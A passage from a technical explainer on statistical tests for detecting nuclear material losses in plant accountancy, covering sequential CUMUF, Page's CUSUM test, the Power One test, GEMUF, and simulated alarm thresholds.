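The total is the same as a single balance over the whole period, so dividing a year into months cannot raise the guaranteed probability of detection. Sandia National Laboratories gives the example of a regulator who wants to detect a loss within three months. The best test is one balance over the three months, and monthly balances do not increase its power against a protracted loss.

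At Rokkasho, a monthly balance has a σ of roughly 6 kg, but the monthly errors add up, and the yearly total still has a σ of 75 kg. If a thief spread a removal of 8 kg over the year in the least detectable way, no test with a 5% false alarm probability could detect it more than about 6% of the time.

Avenhaus and Jaech found that the same limit applies when an operator divides a plant into smaller balance areas. A transfer between two areas is a shipment for one and a receipt for the other, so its measurement cancels when the inspector adds the areas together, just as an intermediate stocktaking does. According to Sandia, their paper considered only random errors, and Burr and Hamada later showed that the limit also holds with systematic errors. The derivation above supports this result, since it applies to any valid covariance matrix, including one with persistent biases.

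The limit applies to the worst case, which a thief may not choose, perhaps because he is in a hurry or has access to the material only once. If 8 kg disappears from the invented plant in a single month, twelve monthly tests with a combined false alarm probability of 5% have about a 92% chance of detecting the loss, usually in the month it happens. A test of the yearly total has only a 27% chance, because a year of measurement error obscures the loss. If the thief spreads the 8 kg evenly over the year, the chance of detection falls to about 12% for the monthly tests and stays at 27% for the yearly test. Smaller balances also show where and when the material went missing, which a plant-wide yearly total cannot do.

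The choice between a yearly total and frequent balances therefore depends on which losses the inspector most needs to catch. The yearly total suits the quantity component of the IAEA's inspection goal, and frequent balances suit the timeliness component.

### Deciding at fixed dates or as the data arrive

*Decision Procedures for Material Balance Sequences* (Avenhaus, 1984) expresses the IAEA's qualitative aims statistically as a high detection probability and a short expected detection time. The saddle-point result solves only the detection-probability problem. For detection time, the natural problem is to minimize the average delay before a true alarm while keeping the average time between false alarms acceptably long. Avenhaus and colleagues report that this problem has no general solution comparable to the Neyman-Pearson test.

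An average detection time makes sense only if monitoring can continue indefinitely, since a loss may escape notice at any given closing. But over an indefinite time, most tests will eventually raise a false alarm at an honest plant, so a false alarm probability of 5% becomes meaningless. Safeguards authorities also have to state at regular intervals that nothing is missing, and a test with no end date does not let them do that.

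Burr and Hamada (2013), in *Revisiting Statistical Aspects of Nuclear Material Accounting*, distinguish period-driven testing, in which the inspector decides at fixed dates whether to raise an alarm, from data-driven testing, in which the inspector decides after each new result. They compared a yearly test of CUMUF with more frequent tests over one-year and two-year periods, with both random and systematic errors, and concluded that the data-driven view is the appropriate one for near-real-time accountancy.

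The two-year period matters because a theft can span two accounting years. Suppose the invented plant recalibrates its transfer instruments monthly, and someone takes 1 kg a month for twelve months. If the theft begins in January, the test at the end of December has a 96% chance of detecting it. If it begins in July, each yearly total includes only 6 kg of the loss, and each year-end test has about a 53% chance of raising an alarm. Together the two tests detect the theft about 80% of the time, but the inspector runs the 5% risk of a false alarm twice.

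For this reason Burr, Hamada and colleagues (2015), in *Hybrid Statistical Testing for Nuclear Material Accounting Data and/or Process Monitoring Data*, favour having inspectors evaluate new data every day or every ten days but make the formal decision once a year. Many plants partly shut down and clean out their equipment each year, which leaves most of the material in forms that are easier to measure.

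### Checking the total at every closing

The truncated sequential CUMUF test, which Beedgen developed in the early 1980s, applies the data-driven approach to the running total within a fixed inspection period. The inspector sets a threshold sₖ for each closing and follows these rules:

- At each closing before the last, raise an alarm if CUMUFₖ exceeds sₖ, and otherwise wait for the next balance.
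- At the last closing, raise an alarm if CUMUFₙ exceeds sₙ, and otherwise conclude that there has been no loss.

The inspector can raise an alarm at any closing but must wait until the last one to make a finding of no loss. The test is called "truncated" because it has this fixed end, which lets the inspector control the false alarm probability for the whole period and gives the authority a date for its statement.

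As with separate monthly tests, checking the total repeatedly requires higher thresholds than a single test. The totals at successive closings are strongly correlated, so these thresholds cannot be calculated with the multiplication rule for independent values. Avenhaus and colleagues choose a form for the thresholds that makes it easy to find, by simulation, the values that give the desired overall false alarm probability.

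If each closing has the same individual chance of a false alarm, each threshold in the three-period example is about 2.05 standard deviations of the total at that closing, which gives 3.2, 3.6 and 3.8 kg. A single test at the end would have a threshold of 3.1 kg. If the thief takes 3 kg in the first period, the sequential test has about a 62% chance of detecting the loss, and a 44% chance of detecting it at the first closing. If he takes the 3 kg in the last period, the chance of detection is only 33%, because the earlier checks used up part of the permitted false alarm probability when there was nothing to find.

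Avenhaus and colleagues proved that a loss that falls entirely in the last period is the hardest for this test to detect, so an inspector can calculate a guaranteed detection probability for the sequential test too. They also looked for the thresholds that make this probability as high as possible. For losses large enough that a single final test would detect them at least half the time, the best thresholds put the whole false alarm probability on the last closing and none on the others. The test is then the same as the plain balance over the whole period and gives no early warning, so an inspector who wants early alarms has to accept a lower guaranteed probability.

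The guarantee can be very low. For a model plant that reprocesses 500 tonnes of fuel a year, Beedgen calculated that the test would detect a loss of 30 kg of plutonium in the last of 23 periods only about 11% of the time. By then the total includes the measurement errors of all 23 periods, which can hide the loss.

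## Running Page's test

Old measurement errors in a running total can also cancel out the evidence of a new theft. Over 24 periods without a loss, the sum of the SITMUF values has a standard deviation of 4.9. If the sum is −5 when a theft begins, the first five units the theft adds only bring it back to zero. Page's test avoids this by dropping the earlier values whenever their combined evidence favours no loss.

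The British statistician E. S. Page published the test in 1954, in a paper on factory inspection in the journal *Biometrika*. A factory needs to keep its production line running while the output is sound and stop it soon after the output deteriorates, without knowing in advance when that will happen. An inspector watching for theft faces the same problem, and nuclear statisticians had taken up the test by the early 1980s. *Timely Detection of Materials Loss* (Markin and Shipley, 1982) compared Page's test with a modified version and with the older sequential test on which it builds, using the expected time to detect a loss and the probability of detecting an abrupt one.

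### From a likelihood ratio to a recursion

The older test is the sequential probability ratio test, which Abraham Wald developed in the United States during the Second World War. Suppose the values y₁, y₂, … are independent and normally distributed with a standard deviation of one, as SITMUF values are. Their mean is zero if nothing is missing and δ if there is a loss. The logarithm of the likelihood ratio for a single value is:

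δy − δ²/2 = δ(y − δ/2)

Dividing by δ leaves y − k, where k = δ/2 is the midpoint between the two means. Each value is therefore evidence of a loss only to the extent that it exceeds k. In Wald's test, the inspector adds up the values of y − k and stops when the sum reaches an upper limit, concluding that there is a loss, or a lower limit, concluding that there is none.

Wald's test assumes that the loss either began with the first observation or never happened. A thief may start at any time, including the month after the inspector has concluded that nothing is missing. Page's solution was to begin a new test at zero each time the old one ended in favour of no loss:

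Sₙ = max(0, Sₙ₋₁ + yₙ − k), with S₀ = 0

The inspector raises an alarm when Sₙ exceeds a threshold h. Basseville and Nikiforov's *Detection of Abrupt Changes* treats the procedure as a repeated sequential probability ratio test.

In Page's original rule, the inspector adds up all the values of y − k from the beginning, without restarts, and raises an alarm when the sum has risen more than h above its lowest earlier point. Avenhaus and colleagues note that this rule raises the same alarms as the one that restarts at zero. Restarting suits a loss with an unknown start because it is equivalent to measuring the rise from the lowest point, which amounts to trying every possible starting period and keeping the one with the strongest evidence. Twelve monthly closings contain 78 stretches of consecutive months in which a loss might lie, and the recursion checks all of them while storing a single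 number.

Gary Lorden showed in 1971 that, when false alarms are rare, no test can have a much shorter worst-case average detection delay than Page's at the same average time between false alarms. George Moustakides proved in 1986 that no test can have a shorter one at all. Both results assume independent observations whose distribution changes once, from one known form to another, but most real losses do not change SITMUF values in that way.

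### One test, several names

Quality engineers call Page's scheme the CUSUM, for cumulative sum, and this is now the usual meaning of the term. Some nuclear accountancy papers used CUSUM for the running total without restarts, which other papers call CUMUF, so readers have to check which meaning a paper uses. *Statistical Near-Real-Time Accountancy Procedures Applied to AGNS Minirun Data Using PROSA* (Beedgen, 1988) includes a "CUSUM Test with Page Thresholds".

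The scheme is called "Page's trend test" in MAPIT, Sandia's accountancy software. The Python library SciPy has a function with almost the same name, but it runs Page's L test, which checks whether several treatments have effects in a predicted order. That test is named after a different Page and doesn't apply here.

### Eight periods by hand

Take eight SITMUF values, with k = 0.5 and h = 3.

| Period | y | y − k | S |
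|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.2 | −0.3 | 0 |
| 2 | −0.9 | −1.4 | 0 |
| 3 | 0.7 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| 4 | 1.3 | 0.8 | 1.0 |
| 5 | 0.4 | −0.1 | 0.9 |
| 6 | 1.6 | 1.1 | 2.0 |
| 7 | 0.9 | 0.4 | 2.4 |
| 8 | 1.5 | 1.0 | 3.4 |

The score passes 3 in period 8 and raises an alarm. None of the eight values exceeds 1.645, the 5% threshold for a single difference, so an inspector who judged each period separately would have seen nothing unusual.

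The score also gives a rough date for the start of the loss. It was last at zero in period 2, so the loss most likely began in period 3. The values average 1.07 from then on. That average tends to overstate the shift because the test selects the stretch where the values look highest.

This version tests only for apparent losses. To test for runs of negative values as well, the inspector can keep a second score and add −y − k to it each period, as Beedgen's program PROSA does. Using the same k and h for both scores doubles the frequency of false alarms.

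### How long until an alarm

Because Page's test has no fixed end, quality engineers judge it by its average run length, the average number of periods until an alarm. This should be long when nothing is missing and short after a loss begins. For a test that compares each value separately with a fixed threshold, the average run length is one divided by the chance of an alarm in a single period.

Page's test needs more work because the chance of an alarm depends on the current score. Let L(z) be the average number of periods to an alarm from a score of z. After the next value the score may fall to zero, exceed h, or land at some point s in between. Avenhaus and colleagues add up these cases to get:

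L(z) = 1 + L(0)F(k − z) + ∫₀ʰ L(s) f(s + k − z) ds

Here f is the probability density of y and F its cumulative distribution function. A computer can solve the equation numerically. For hand calculation, the statistician David Siegmund found a good approximation for a test that starts at zero:

average run length ≈ (e^(−2Δb) + 2Δb − 1) / (2Δ²), with Δ = μ − k and b = h + 1.166

In this formula, μ is the actual mean of the values, and Δ is the average change in the score per period before any restart. Δ is not the size of the loss here. The 1.166 corrects for the score moving in jumps and overshooting its limits. When Δ is zero, the formula becomes b².

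For k = 0.5 and h = 3, b is 4.166. Without a loss, Δ is −0.5 and the average run length is about 119 periods. If a loss raises every value by one σ, Δ is +0.5 and the average falls to 6.4 periods. A plant that closes its books monthly would get a false alarm about once in ten years and detect the loss in about six months.

The time to the first false alarm varies widely around the average of 119 periods. False alarms occur almost at random, so the first could come in the first year, and the chance of one in any twelve periods is a little under 10%. At a plant with weekly closings, 119 periods is only a little over two years.

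### Choosing k and h

Many authors call k the reference value because the test compares every observation with it. It can also be thought of as an allowance that the inspector subtracts each period. The likelihood ratio implies that k should be half the shift that the inspector most wants to detect, in units of σ. Shoman gives the same rule of thumb and adds that k should generally be smaller for small, protracted losses and larger for abrupt ones.

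Once k is fixed, h sets the frequency of false alarms. With k at 0.5, raising h from 3 to 4 lengthens the average time to a false alarm from 119 periods to 338, but the average time to detect a one-σ shift only from 6.4 to 8.3. The false-alarm time grows more because the score drifts downwards when there is no loss, so only a rare run of high values can carry it to the threshold, whereas a loss makes it drift upwards until it reaches the threshold.

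The table compares three versions of Page's test with a test that checks each value separately. All four average 119 periods between false alarms, and the figures for Page's test come from Siegmund's formula.

| Shift in every value | Separate values, threshold 2.39 | Page's test, k = 1, h = 1.58 | Page's test, k = 0.5, h = 3 | Page's test, k = 0.25, h = 4.70 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25σ | 62 periods | 50 | 40 | 34 |
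| 0.5σ | 34 | 24 | 17 | 16 |
| 1σ | 12 | 7.6 | 6.4 | 6.9 |
| 2σ | 2.9 | 2.3 | 2.6 | 3.2 |

In each of the last three rows, the version with k at half the shift is the fastest. A wrong guess about the size of the shift adds only a modest delay. An inspector who prepares for a shift of one σ waits 17 periods instead of 16 if the actual shift is half a σ. For shifts of one σ or less, using Page's test matters more than the exact value of k.

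The advantage disappears for large shifts. The separate test detects a shift of three σ in 1.4 periods on average, while Page's test with k = 0.5 takes about 1.8. Page's test is slower because, when the score starts at zero, a single value must exceed k + h = 3.5 to raise an alarm. The separate test is equivalent to Page's test with h set to zero and k set to the separate test's threshold.

### A discrepancy in the MAPIT documentation

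Anyone who runs the test in MAPIT needs to know which k it uses, but the documentation is inconsistent. The theory chapter of Shoman's 2024 guide, written for version 1.4.6, states that k is 0.5 and that only users who call the software from their own programs can change it. The tutorial in the same guide gives k as 0 and calls that ideal for a one-unit shift in SITMUF, although the guide's own rule of thumb gives 0.5 as the ideal for such a shift.

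Sandia National Laboratories' online documentation has not resolved the conflict. *Page's trend test* gives k as 0.5 for version 1.4.6, the latest listed on the project's home page, while the tutorial, *MAPIT Introduction*, still gives 0. The tutorial is probably out of date, because *StatsTests*, the reference page for the function itself, lists 0.5 as the default. With h at 3, false alarms would come every 17 periods on average if k were 0, and every 119 if it were 0.5. An inspector who took h from published tables could therefore get a false alarm rate far from the intended one, though one who set h by simulating the plant in MAPIT would compensate for the difference without noticing it.

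The printed code has a more serious problem. Both the guide and the online theory page give the correct recursion, but the code beneath it adds the previous SITMUF value to the current one where it should add the previous score. As printed, the function uses only two periods at a time and accumulates nothing. On the eight values above, its score would never exceed 2.0, and it would miss the alarm in period 8. Users should check the code in their own copy before relying on its scores.

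### When the loss does not produce a constant shift

The run lengths in the table assume that a loss raises every value by the same amount. A constant loss does not raise all SITMUF values equally, so Avenhaus and colleagues could write an exact equation for the average run length on SITMUF only when there is no loss. For the original differences, they derived equations for both cases that account for the correlations. They still preferred SITMUF, because the test performs much better on it, and relied on simulation.

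In the three-period example, where all errors are random, the expected values climb towards 1.41 if a thief keeps taking 1 kg per period. With k = 0.5, their total excess over k is more than 3 by the sixth period.

At the invented plant, which does not recalibrate its instruments, the same theft of 1 kg a month raises the expected value to 0.71 at most. The excess over k totals only 0.54 after five months, and by then the score has almost no upward drift. Page's test removes the weight of old random errors, but it can't distinguish steady theft from steady bias any better than the running total.

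In Picard's uranium conversion example, where bias dominates, the loss that starts after ten clean days keeps the expected SITMUF value above 0.5 for 17 days. The excess above 0.5 adds up to 4.3 over those days, passing 3 on the seventh day of the loss. If the same loss starts on the first day after a cleanout, the expected value stays above 0.5 for only three days and the excess adds up to 0.8, so an alarm depends mostly on chance.

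An error in the inspector's model of the instruments has a similar effect in the other direction. If an unrecognized bias raises every value by e, the score behaves as if the inspector had chosen an allowance of k − e. With k = 0.5 and h = 3, an upward bias of 0.25σ cuts the average time between false alarms from 119 periods to 40. A downward bias of the same size lengthens it to about 450 periods and makes real losses harder to find. In the simulation where Beedgen understated the input errors, Page's score went far outside its thresholds, as the running total did.

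### Two Page's tests on one series

No single k is best for both abrupt and protracted losses. In a series of papers in the 1980s, Barry Jones, of the plant operator British Nuclear Fuels (BNFL), therefore ran two Page's tests on the same SITMUF series, one with a large k and a small h for abrupt losses, and one with a small k and a large h for protracted losses. The inspector investigates when either score exceeds its threshold.

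Suppose the inspector uses k = 1 and h = 1.93 for the first test and k = 0.25 and h = 5.92 for the second. Each test alone would raise a false alarm about every 240 periods. Together they raise one every 120 periods or somewhat less often, since some of their false alarms coincide. If both scores start at zero, a single value with an expected size of three σ has about a 53% chance of setting off the first test immediately, but less than a 0.1% chance of setting off the second. The second test detects a steady shift of half a σ in about 21 periods on average, and the first in about 36.

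Each test in the joint scheme has to use a higher threshold than it would alone, so the scheme takes a few periods longer to detect a slow loss. The single test with k = 0.5 and h = 3 detects the half-σ shift in about 17 periods, with roughly the same frequency of false alarms as the joint scheme, but it has only a 31% chance of catching the three-σ value at once. An inspector who worries about both kinds of loss may reasonably accept the longer delay.

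Jones's scheme was partly an answer to Avenhaus and Jaech, whose result on the guaranteed probability of detection had cast doubt on the value of frequent balances. In a later retrospective, *Near Real Time Materials Accountancy at BNFL*, Jones called near-real-time accountancy vastly superior to the conventional kind. He said it detected abrupt losses faster and with higher probability, and gave much greater control of protracted losses and biases. He did not claim a higher probability of detecting protracted losses, which would have conflicted with the Avenhaus-Jaech limit if the thief chose the least detectable pattern. Jones worked for BNFL, whose accounts later failed to reveal the leak at Thorp for about eight months, so his verdict on the statistics does not show how well the company applied them.

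Specialists have continued to use the joint scheme. *Revisiting Statistical Aspects of Nuclear Material Accounting* included joint Page's tests on both the original and the transformed differences in its comparison, and Shoman mentions running two tests with different pairs of h and k. But Avenhaus and colleagues objected to proposals to run all the available procedures at once, because the inspector would lose control of the false alarms.

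### The Power One test

Page's test raises a false alarm sooner or later at any honest plant. Herbert Robbins and his colleagues developed a family of tests in the 1960s that need not do so. In their simplest form, the inspector adds up the values without an allowance or restarts, and compares the sum with a threshold that rises over time. One suitable threshold after n periods is:

√[(n + 1)(ln(n + 1) + 2 ln(1/α))]

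If nothing is missing, the chance that the sum ever crosses this threshold is at most α, however long the test runs. A constant upward shift makes the sum grow in proportion to n, while the threshold grows only a little faster than √n. The sum therefore eventually crosses the threshold with probability one, which is why this is called a test of power one.

Eventual detection may come too late to be useful. With α at 5% and a shift of one σ from the first period, the average sum passes the threshold in the tenth period. If the shift begins after 24 clean periods, the average sum does not pass until the 22nd period of the loss, because the threshold has kept rising. Page's test with k = 0.5 and h = 3 takes six or seven periods to detect the shift in either case, but it occasionally raises false alarms.

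Persistent bias also undermines the guarantee of detection, which holds for a constant shift in the average SITMUF value. If a plant never recalibrates its instruments, a constant loss produces SITMUF values whose average shrinks towards zero, and the sum grows too slowly to guarantee that it will cross the threshold.

Emeigh, Kern and Goldman (1985), in *Sequential Test Procedures for Inventory Differences*, simulated Page's test and the Power One test on a hypothetical uranium conversion process to see whether they suited series of inventory differences. Version 1.0 of PROSA applied both tests, along with the sequential CUMUF test, to the transformed differences. It ended all three after a fixed number of periods and set their thresholds by simulation. A fixed end date removes the main attraction of the Power One test, its control of the false alarm probability, because the inspector can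 then control that probability for any test.

After applying the program to various data sets, Beedgen reported in 1987 that the Power One test added little to what Page's test already detected, which did not surprise him because the two statistics are very similar. Some losses were still hard to detect with either Page's test or the running total, and he proposed replacing the Power One test with a new one, GEMUF, based on the Neyman-Pearson test instead of a cumulative sum.

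## Running the GEMUF test

Rolf Seifert, a colleague of Beedgen's at Karlsruhe, presented GEMUF at an IAEA symposium in 1986. The name is short for *geschätzter MUF*, German for "estimated MUF". In *Der GEMUF-Test und Fragen zur Near-Real-Time-Accountancy* (1987), Seifert derived several versions of the test and simulated them on a model reprocessing plant.

### Estimating the loss pattern from the data

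The Neyman-Pearson test uses the statistic mᵀΣ⁻¹d, which requires the loss pattern m. The inspector doesn't know m, but the observed differences are an estimate of it, since each one averages the amount taken in its period. Seifert therefore put d in place of m:

GEMUFₙ = dᵀΣ⁻¹d

At each closing, the inspector recomputes the statistic from all the differences so far and compares it with a threshold for that period. The decision rules are the same as in the truncated sequential CUMUF test.

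Seifert points out that the test of the plain total belongs to the same family. Replacing m with m*, the pattern that is hardest to detect, gives the sum of the differences. The total therefore relies on one pattern fixed in advance. GEMUF instead takes the pattern from the data, with the drawback that its estimate for each period comes from a single noisy measurement.

### The statistic as a sum of squares

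The Cholesky factor gives a simpler form of the statistic. Since Σ = CCᵀ and the SITMUF values are y = C⁻¹d:

dᵀΣ⁻¹d = dᵀ(C⁻¹)ᵀC⁻¹d = yᵀy = y₁² + y₂² + … + yₙ²

GEMUF is the sum of the squared SITMUF values. In the three-period example, a difference of 1 kg in each period gives SITMUF values of 0.63, 0.97 and 1.17, whose squares add to 2.7. Computing dᵀΣ⁻¹d from the differences d and their covariance matrix Σ gives the same figure.

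Sandia's accountancy software computes GEMUF by inverting a matrix at every closing, and the matrix grows each time. An inspector who already has the SITMUF series can instead square the newest value and add it to the previous GEMUF total.

If nothing is missing and the errors follow a normal distribution, the sum of the squares of n SITMUF values follows a chi-square distribution with n degrees of freedom. Its mean is n and its standard deviation is √(2n) for any plant. The table applies the test to the eight SITMUF values used for Page's test. The last column gives the value that the statistic would exceed 5% of the time at that closing if there had been no loss.

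| Period | SITMUF | Square | GEMUF | 5% chi-square threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.2 | 0.04 | 0.04 | 3.84 |
| 2 | −0.9 | 0.81 | 0.85 | 5.99 |
| 3 | 0.7 | 0.49 | 1.34 | 7.81 |
| 4 | 1.3 | 1.69 | 3.03 | 9.49 |
| 5 | 0.4 | 0.16 | 3.19 | 11.07 |
| 6 | 1.6 | 2.56 | 5.75 | 12.59 |
| 7 | 0.9 | 0.81 | 6.56 | 14.07 |
| 8 | 1.5 | 2.25 | 8.81 | 15.51 |

GEMUF ends at 8.81, close to the average of 8 for a plant with no loss. Such a plant would produce a value at least that high 36% of the time. Page's test raised an alarm on this series because six positive values in a row are unusual. GEMUF would have given the same result if some of those values had been negative or they had come in a different order.

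These thresholds apply to each closing separately. PROSA sets higher thresholds by simulation to hold the overall false alarm probability at 5%, as it does for its other tests.

### Gains count as losses

If the last value in the table were 3.2 instead of 1.5, GEMUF would reach 16.80 and exceed the threshold. A value of −3.2 would give the same result, because squaring removes the sign. An apparent gain can therefore set off the alarm, for example when staff recover powder that earlier stocktakings missed. An inspector has to look at the underlying values to tell an apparent gain from an apparent loss.

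Counting negative values also helps when a real loss makes later SITMUF values negative, as in Picard's uranium conversion example. These values lower the score in a one-sided Page's test, but GEMUF counts their squares as evidence of a loss.

### How noise dilutes a slow loss

A loss raises the average of GEMUF from n to n + D², where D is the quantity that determines the power of the Neyman-Pearson test. For a single test at a fixed closing, the detection probability of GEMUF depends only on D and n, so the loss pattern hardest for the Neyman-Pearson test to detect is also the hardest for GEMUF.

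Every new period adds a squared measurement error to the statistic, whether or not it adds evidence of a loss. Suppose a loss raises every SITMUF value by δ. After n periods, the loss has raised GEMUF by nδ² on average, and GEMUF's standard deviation without a loss is √(2n), so the ratio of the two is δ²√(n/2). If the inspector added the values without squaring them, the ratio would be δ√n. Squaring makes a small δ much smaller, so evidence of a loss builds up far more slowly in GEMUF than in the plain sum.

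With δ at 0.5, a single GEMUF test after 12 periods has about a 15% chance of detecting the loss. The Neyman-Pearson test for a steady shift, which here uses the plain sum of the SITMUF values, has a 53% chance. After 48 periods, the chances rise to about 31% and 97%.

Noise from earlier periods also makes an abrupt loss harder to detect. In the first period, a SITMUF value of 1.96 is enough to exceed the 5% threshold. By the 24th period, the threshold is 36.4. The 23 earlier squares add up to 23 on average, so the newest value must reach about 3.7. GEMUF never restarts, so the earlier squares remain in the total until the inspection period ends.

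### The smoothed variant

Seifert tried to reduce the noise by averaging neighbouring differences before using them as the estimated loss pattern. The version he preferred, V5B3, uses five differences and gives the middle one three times the weight of the others:

m̂ᵢ = (dᵢ₋₂ + dᵢ₋₁ + 3dᵢ + dᵢ₊₁ + dᵢ₊₂) / 7

The statistic is then m̂ᵀΣ⁻¹d, where m̂ is the smoothed estimate of the pattern and d is still the column of original differences. The statistic is no longer a sum of squares, so the chi-square thresholds don't apply and the inspector has to find new ones by simulation.

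If the differences were independent and equally accurate, the weighting would cut the variance of each estimate to about 27% (13/49) of its original value. But the averaging also biases the estimates. A loss of 7 kg in one period appears as 3 kg in that period and 1 kg in each of the two periods before it and the two after it. A constant loss is unchanged except in its first and last periods, where the average includes periods with no loss.

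Seifert measured this bias by adding up the absolute errors in the average estimates. For the 7 kg loss, these errors add up to 4 kg for the period of the theft and 4 kg for the neighbouring periods. The unsmoothed differences (version V1) have no bias but the highest variance. Seifert also tried plain averages of three, four and five differences. Giving the middle difference more weight was a compromise that kept more of the shape of the loss while still removing much of the noise.

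The full formula needs two later balances, so the inspector cannot complete the estimate for a given month until two months afterwards. Seifert's 1987 report deals with this by shortening the average at the ends of the series. For the newest period j, once there are at least three balances, the estimate is:

m̂ⱼ = (dⱼ₋₂ + dⱼ₋₁ + 3dⱼ) / 5

The inspector can therefore make a decision at every closing and revise the recent estimates as new balances arrive. According to the documentation page *GEMUF*, Sandia National Laboratories' software instead leaves the first two and last two periods blank, because Seifert's original paper did not explain how to treat the ends of the series. Anyone using the software to watch for a recent theft has to wait for later balances or add the shorter averages from the 1987 report.

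### Seifert's simulations

The model plant reprocesses 1,000 tonnes of fuel a year, containing about 10 tonnes of plutonium. It balances its plutonium accounts every 15 working days for 20 periods and holds about 450 kg of plutonium in process. The measurements of incoming plutonium have random and systematic errors of 1% each, and technicians never recalibrate the instruments. These assumptions give a σ of 5.5 kg for a single balance and 89 kg for the total over all 20 periods. Nearly all of the 89 kg comes from systematic error.

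Seifert tested losses that were constant over the 20 periods, came in two blocks of four periods, or fell in four isolated periods. He also tested alternating patterns, in which material disappears in some periods and reappears in others, with a net loss at the end. The table gives the chance of detection by the end of the 20 periods, with the overall false alarm probability held to at most 5%. Each figure comes from 1,000 or 1,200 simulated runs, so differences of two or three percentage points mean little.

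| Loss pattern | Total loss | Unsmoothed (V1) | Smoothed (V5B3) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant, first 13 periods | 40 kg | 74% | 88% |
| Constant, 13 periods in the middle | 40 kg | 55% | 68% |
| Constant, last 13 periods | 40 kg | 76% | 91% |
| Two blocks of four periods, three timings | 40 kg | 94–97% | 96–99% |
| Periods 1, 5, 9 and 13 | 40 kg | 98% | 92% |
| Periods 4, 8, 12 and 16 | 40 kg | 93% | 71% |
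| Periods 8, 12, 16 and 20 | 40 kg | 97% | 93% |
| Alternating, four patterns | 40 kg net | 70% to over 99% | 53–96% |
| Constant, all 20 periods | 100 kg | 10% | 14% |
| Constant, all 20 periods | 300 kg | 68% | 83% |

Smoothing improved the results for long constant losses and worsened them for isolated ones. With 10 kg missing in every fourth period, the smoothed estimate is about 4.3 kg in the period of each theft, 1.4 kg in the periods next to it and 2.9 kg halfway to the next theft, which no longer looks much like four separate removals. Over the ten cases without alternating losses (counting the 20-period loss only at 100 kg), the average detection probability was 81% for V5B3 and 79% for V1. When Seifert included the four alternating patterns, V1 had the higher average, 82% against 81%. He recommended V5B3 for general use and V1 where isolated losses were the main concern.

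Seifert's figures support a weaker claim of robustness than the one he made. He called the test robust because its results were very close to those of the Neyman-Pearson tests for every loss pattern he considered. With his error variances, the Neyman-Pearson formula gives a detection probability of at least 98% for all nine of the 40 kg losses in the first seven rows of the table, while V5B3's is at least 68%. V5B3 comes within a few points of the Neyman-Pearson value for the blocks of four, but is about 30 points below it for the constant loss in the middle and almost as far below it for the thefts in periods 4, 8, 12 and 16.

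A constant loss over all 20 periods was much harder to detect. V5B3 detected a loss of 100 kg 14% of the time, compared with 30% for the best possible test. For 300 kg, the figures were 83% and 96%. Such a loss is hard to distinguish from instrument bias even with the best test, and GEMUF adds noise to the limited evidence.

### How soon the alarm comes

Seifert plotted detection times as curves showing how the chance of an alarm grew over the 20 periods. In his trials with a total loss of 50 kg, V5B3 responded quickly when a loss followed several periods without losses. With blocks of losses in periods 3–6 and 12–15, its detection probability passed 50% soon after the first block began and rose again when that block ended.

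When the constant loss covered the first 13 periods, the alarm usually came only after the theft had stopped. The earlier formulas explain the delay. For a 40 kg loss, D² is only about 0.5 at the end of the 13th period, so the unsmoothed statistic averages 13.5 instead of 13. The later balances show that the instruments are not biased, and D² rises to about 21 by the 20th period. By then the missing plutonium has been gone for up to 20 periods, and an inspector who looked only for a theft in the month of the alarm would miss it.

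When the loss lasted all 20 periods, the smoothed test tended to raise an alarm near the beginning or not at all. So Seifert's description of GEMUF as very sensitive in its detection time applies best to losses with a clear start or end within the series.

### Sensitivity to the covariance matrix

All these results assume that the inspector knows Σ. Sandia National Laboratories warns that GEMUF is very sensitive to a misspecified covariance matrix, which follows from its chi-square form. If the inspector's model understates every standard deviation by 10%, each squared SITMUF value is about 23% too large on average. After 20 periods, the chance of exceeding the 5% chi-square threshold when no material is missing is then about 19%. If the understatement is 20%, the chance is about 45%. The same errors would raise the false alarm probability of a single one-sided test of the total from 5% to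 only 7% and 9%, respectively. Setting the thresholds by simulation does not correct the problem if the simulation uses the same wrong matrix.

An error in one part of the model can cause a false alarm. Some combinations of the differences have a very small variance because most of the measurement error cancels. GEMUF divides the square of each combination by its variance, so even a small measurement error left out of the model can make the result look significant.

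The effect appeared in real data a few years later. In *Application of Near Real Time Accountancy to Nuclear Material Balance Data*, Seifert (1990) applied the unsmoothed test to balances from the Karlsruhe reprocessing plant, using two models of its measurement errors. For the first, he estimated the stocktaking error by comparing successive measurements of the same stock during periods when no material moved in or out, which gave a random error of 3.3%. For the second, he calculated it from the uncertainties in volume and concentration, which gave a random error of 1.56% and a systematic error of 0.86%. The errors for transfers were the same in both models.

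GEMUF raised no alarm with the first model, but with the second it raised one in every period except the first. Seifert thought the second model was too optimistic because it treated the whole plant as one block and ignored how the plutonium was distributed among the equipment. His first calculations with a more detailed model agreed with the data. But an inspector can conclude from an alarm that the error model is wrong only if there is some other reason to believe that nothing is missing. Otherwise, enlarging the assumed errors until the alarm disappears could hide a real loss.

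Beedgen faced a similar choice in his 1988 analysis of a uranium trial at the Barnwell plant in South Carolina. The operator's estimates of the measurement error for the stock in four processing columns ranged from 20% to 76%, and Beedgen used the lowest. GEMUF raised no alarm over 19 five-hour balances. A larger estimate would have lowered the statistic, so using the lowest could not have suppressed an alarm. Larger estimates would also have made a real loss harder to detect. For this reason, Burr and Hamada call the covariance matrix the key quantity in determining the probability of detection in *Bayesian Updating of Material Balances Covariance Matrices Using Training Data* (2020).

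## Setting alarm thresholds and investigating alarms

Whether Seifert got alarms at Karlsruhe depended on which error model he chose. The other tests also depend on the error model, because inspectors use it to set the thresholds.

### Finding a threshold by simulation

A threshold for a single balance is a multiple of σ from a table. Most tests that an inspector applies at every closing have no exact formula, so statisticians simulate the plant. Sandia National Laboratories' *Exercise 4*, a tutorial for its accountancy software, walks users through the method and gives 5% a year as the usual false alarm probability. The steps are:

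1. Draw the measurement errors for one year in which nothing goes missing. Draw new systematic errors only at each recalibration.
2. Compute the year's inventory differences, transform them if the test requires it, and record the highest score the test reaches at any closing.
3. Repeat this for many simulated years.
4. Set the threshold at the score that 5% of the years exceed.

To estimate the detection probability, the inspector adds a loss to the simulated accounts and counts how many years exceed the same threshold.

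For Page's test on twelve monthly SITMUF values, with an allowance k of 0.5, the threshold h is about 3.4. The threshold of 3 used in the earlier examples would give a false alarm in about 8% of years.

With SITMUF, the inspector can draw independent normal values with a standard deviation of one, but this shortcut is safe only if the error model is right.

### More closings and more tests

Measurement error can cause a false alarm at any closing, so the chance of at least one false alarm grows with the number of closings. The table shows this effect for independent SITMUF values with a one-sided test. The last two columns give the thresholds that keep the false alarm probability at 5% a year.

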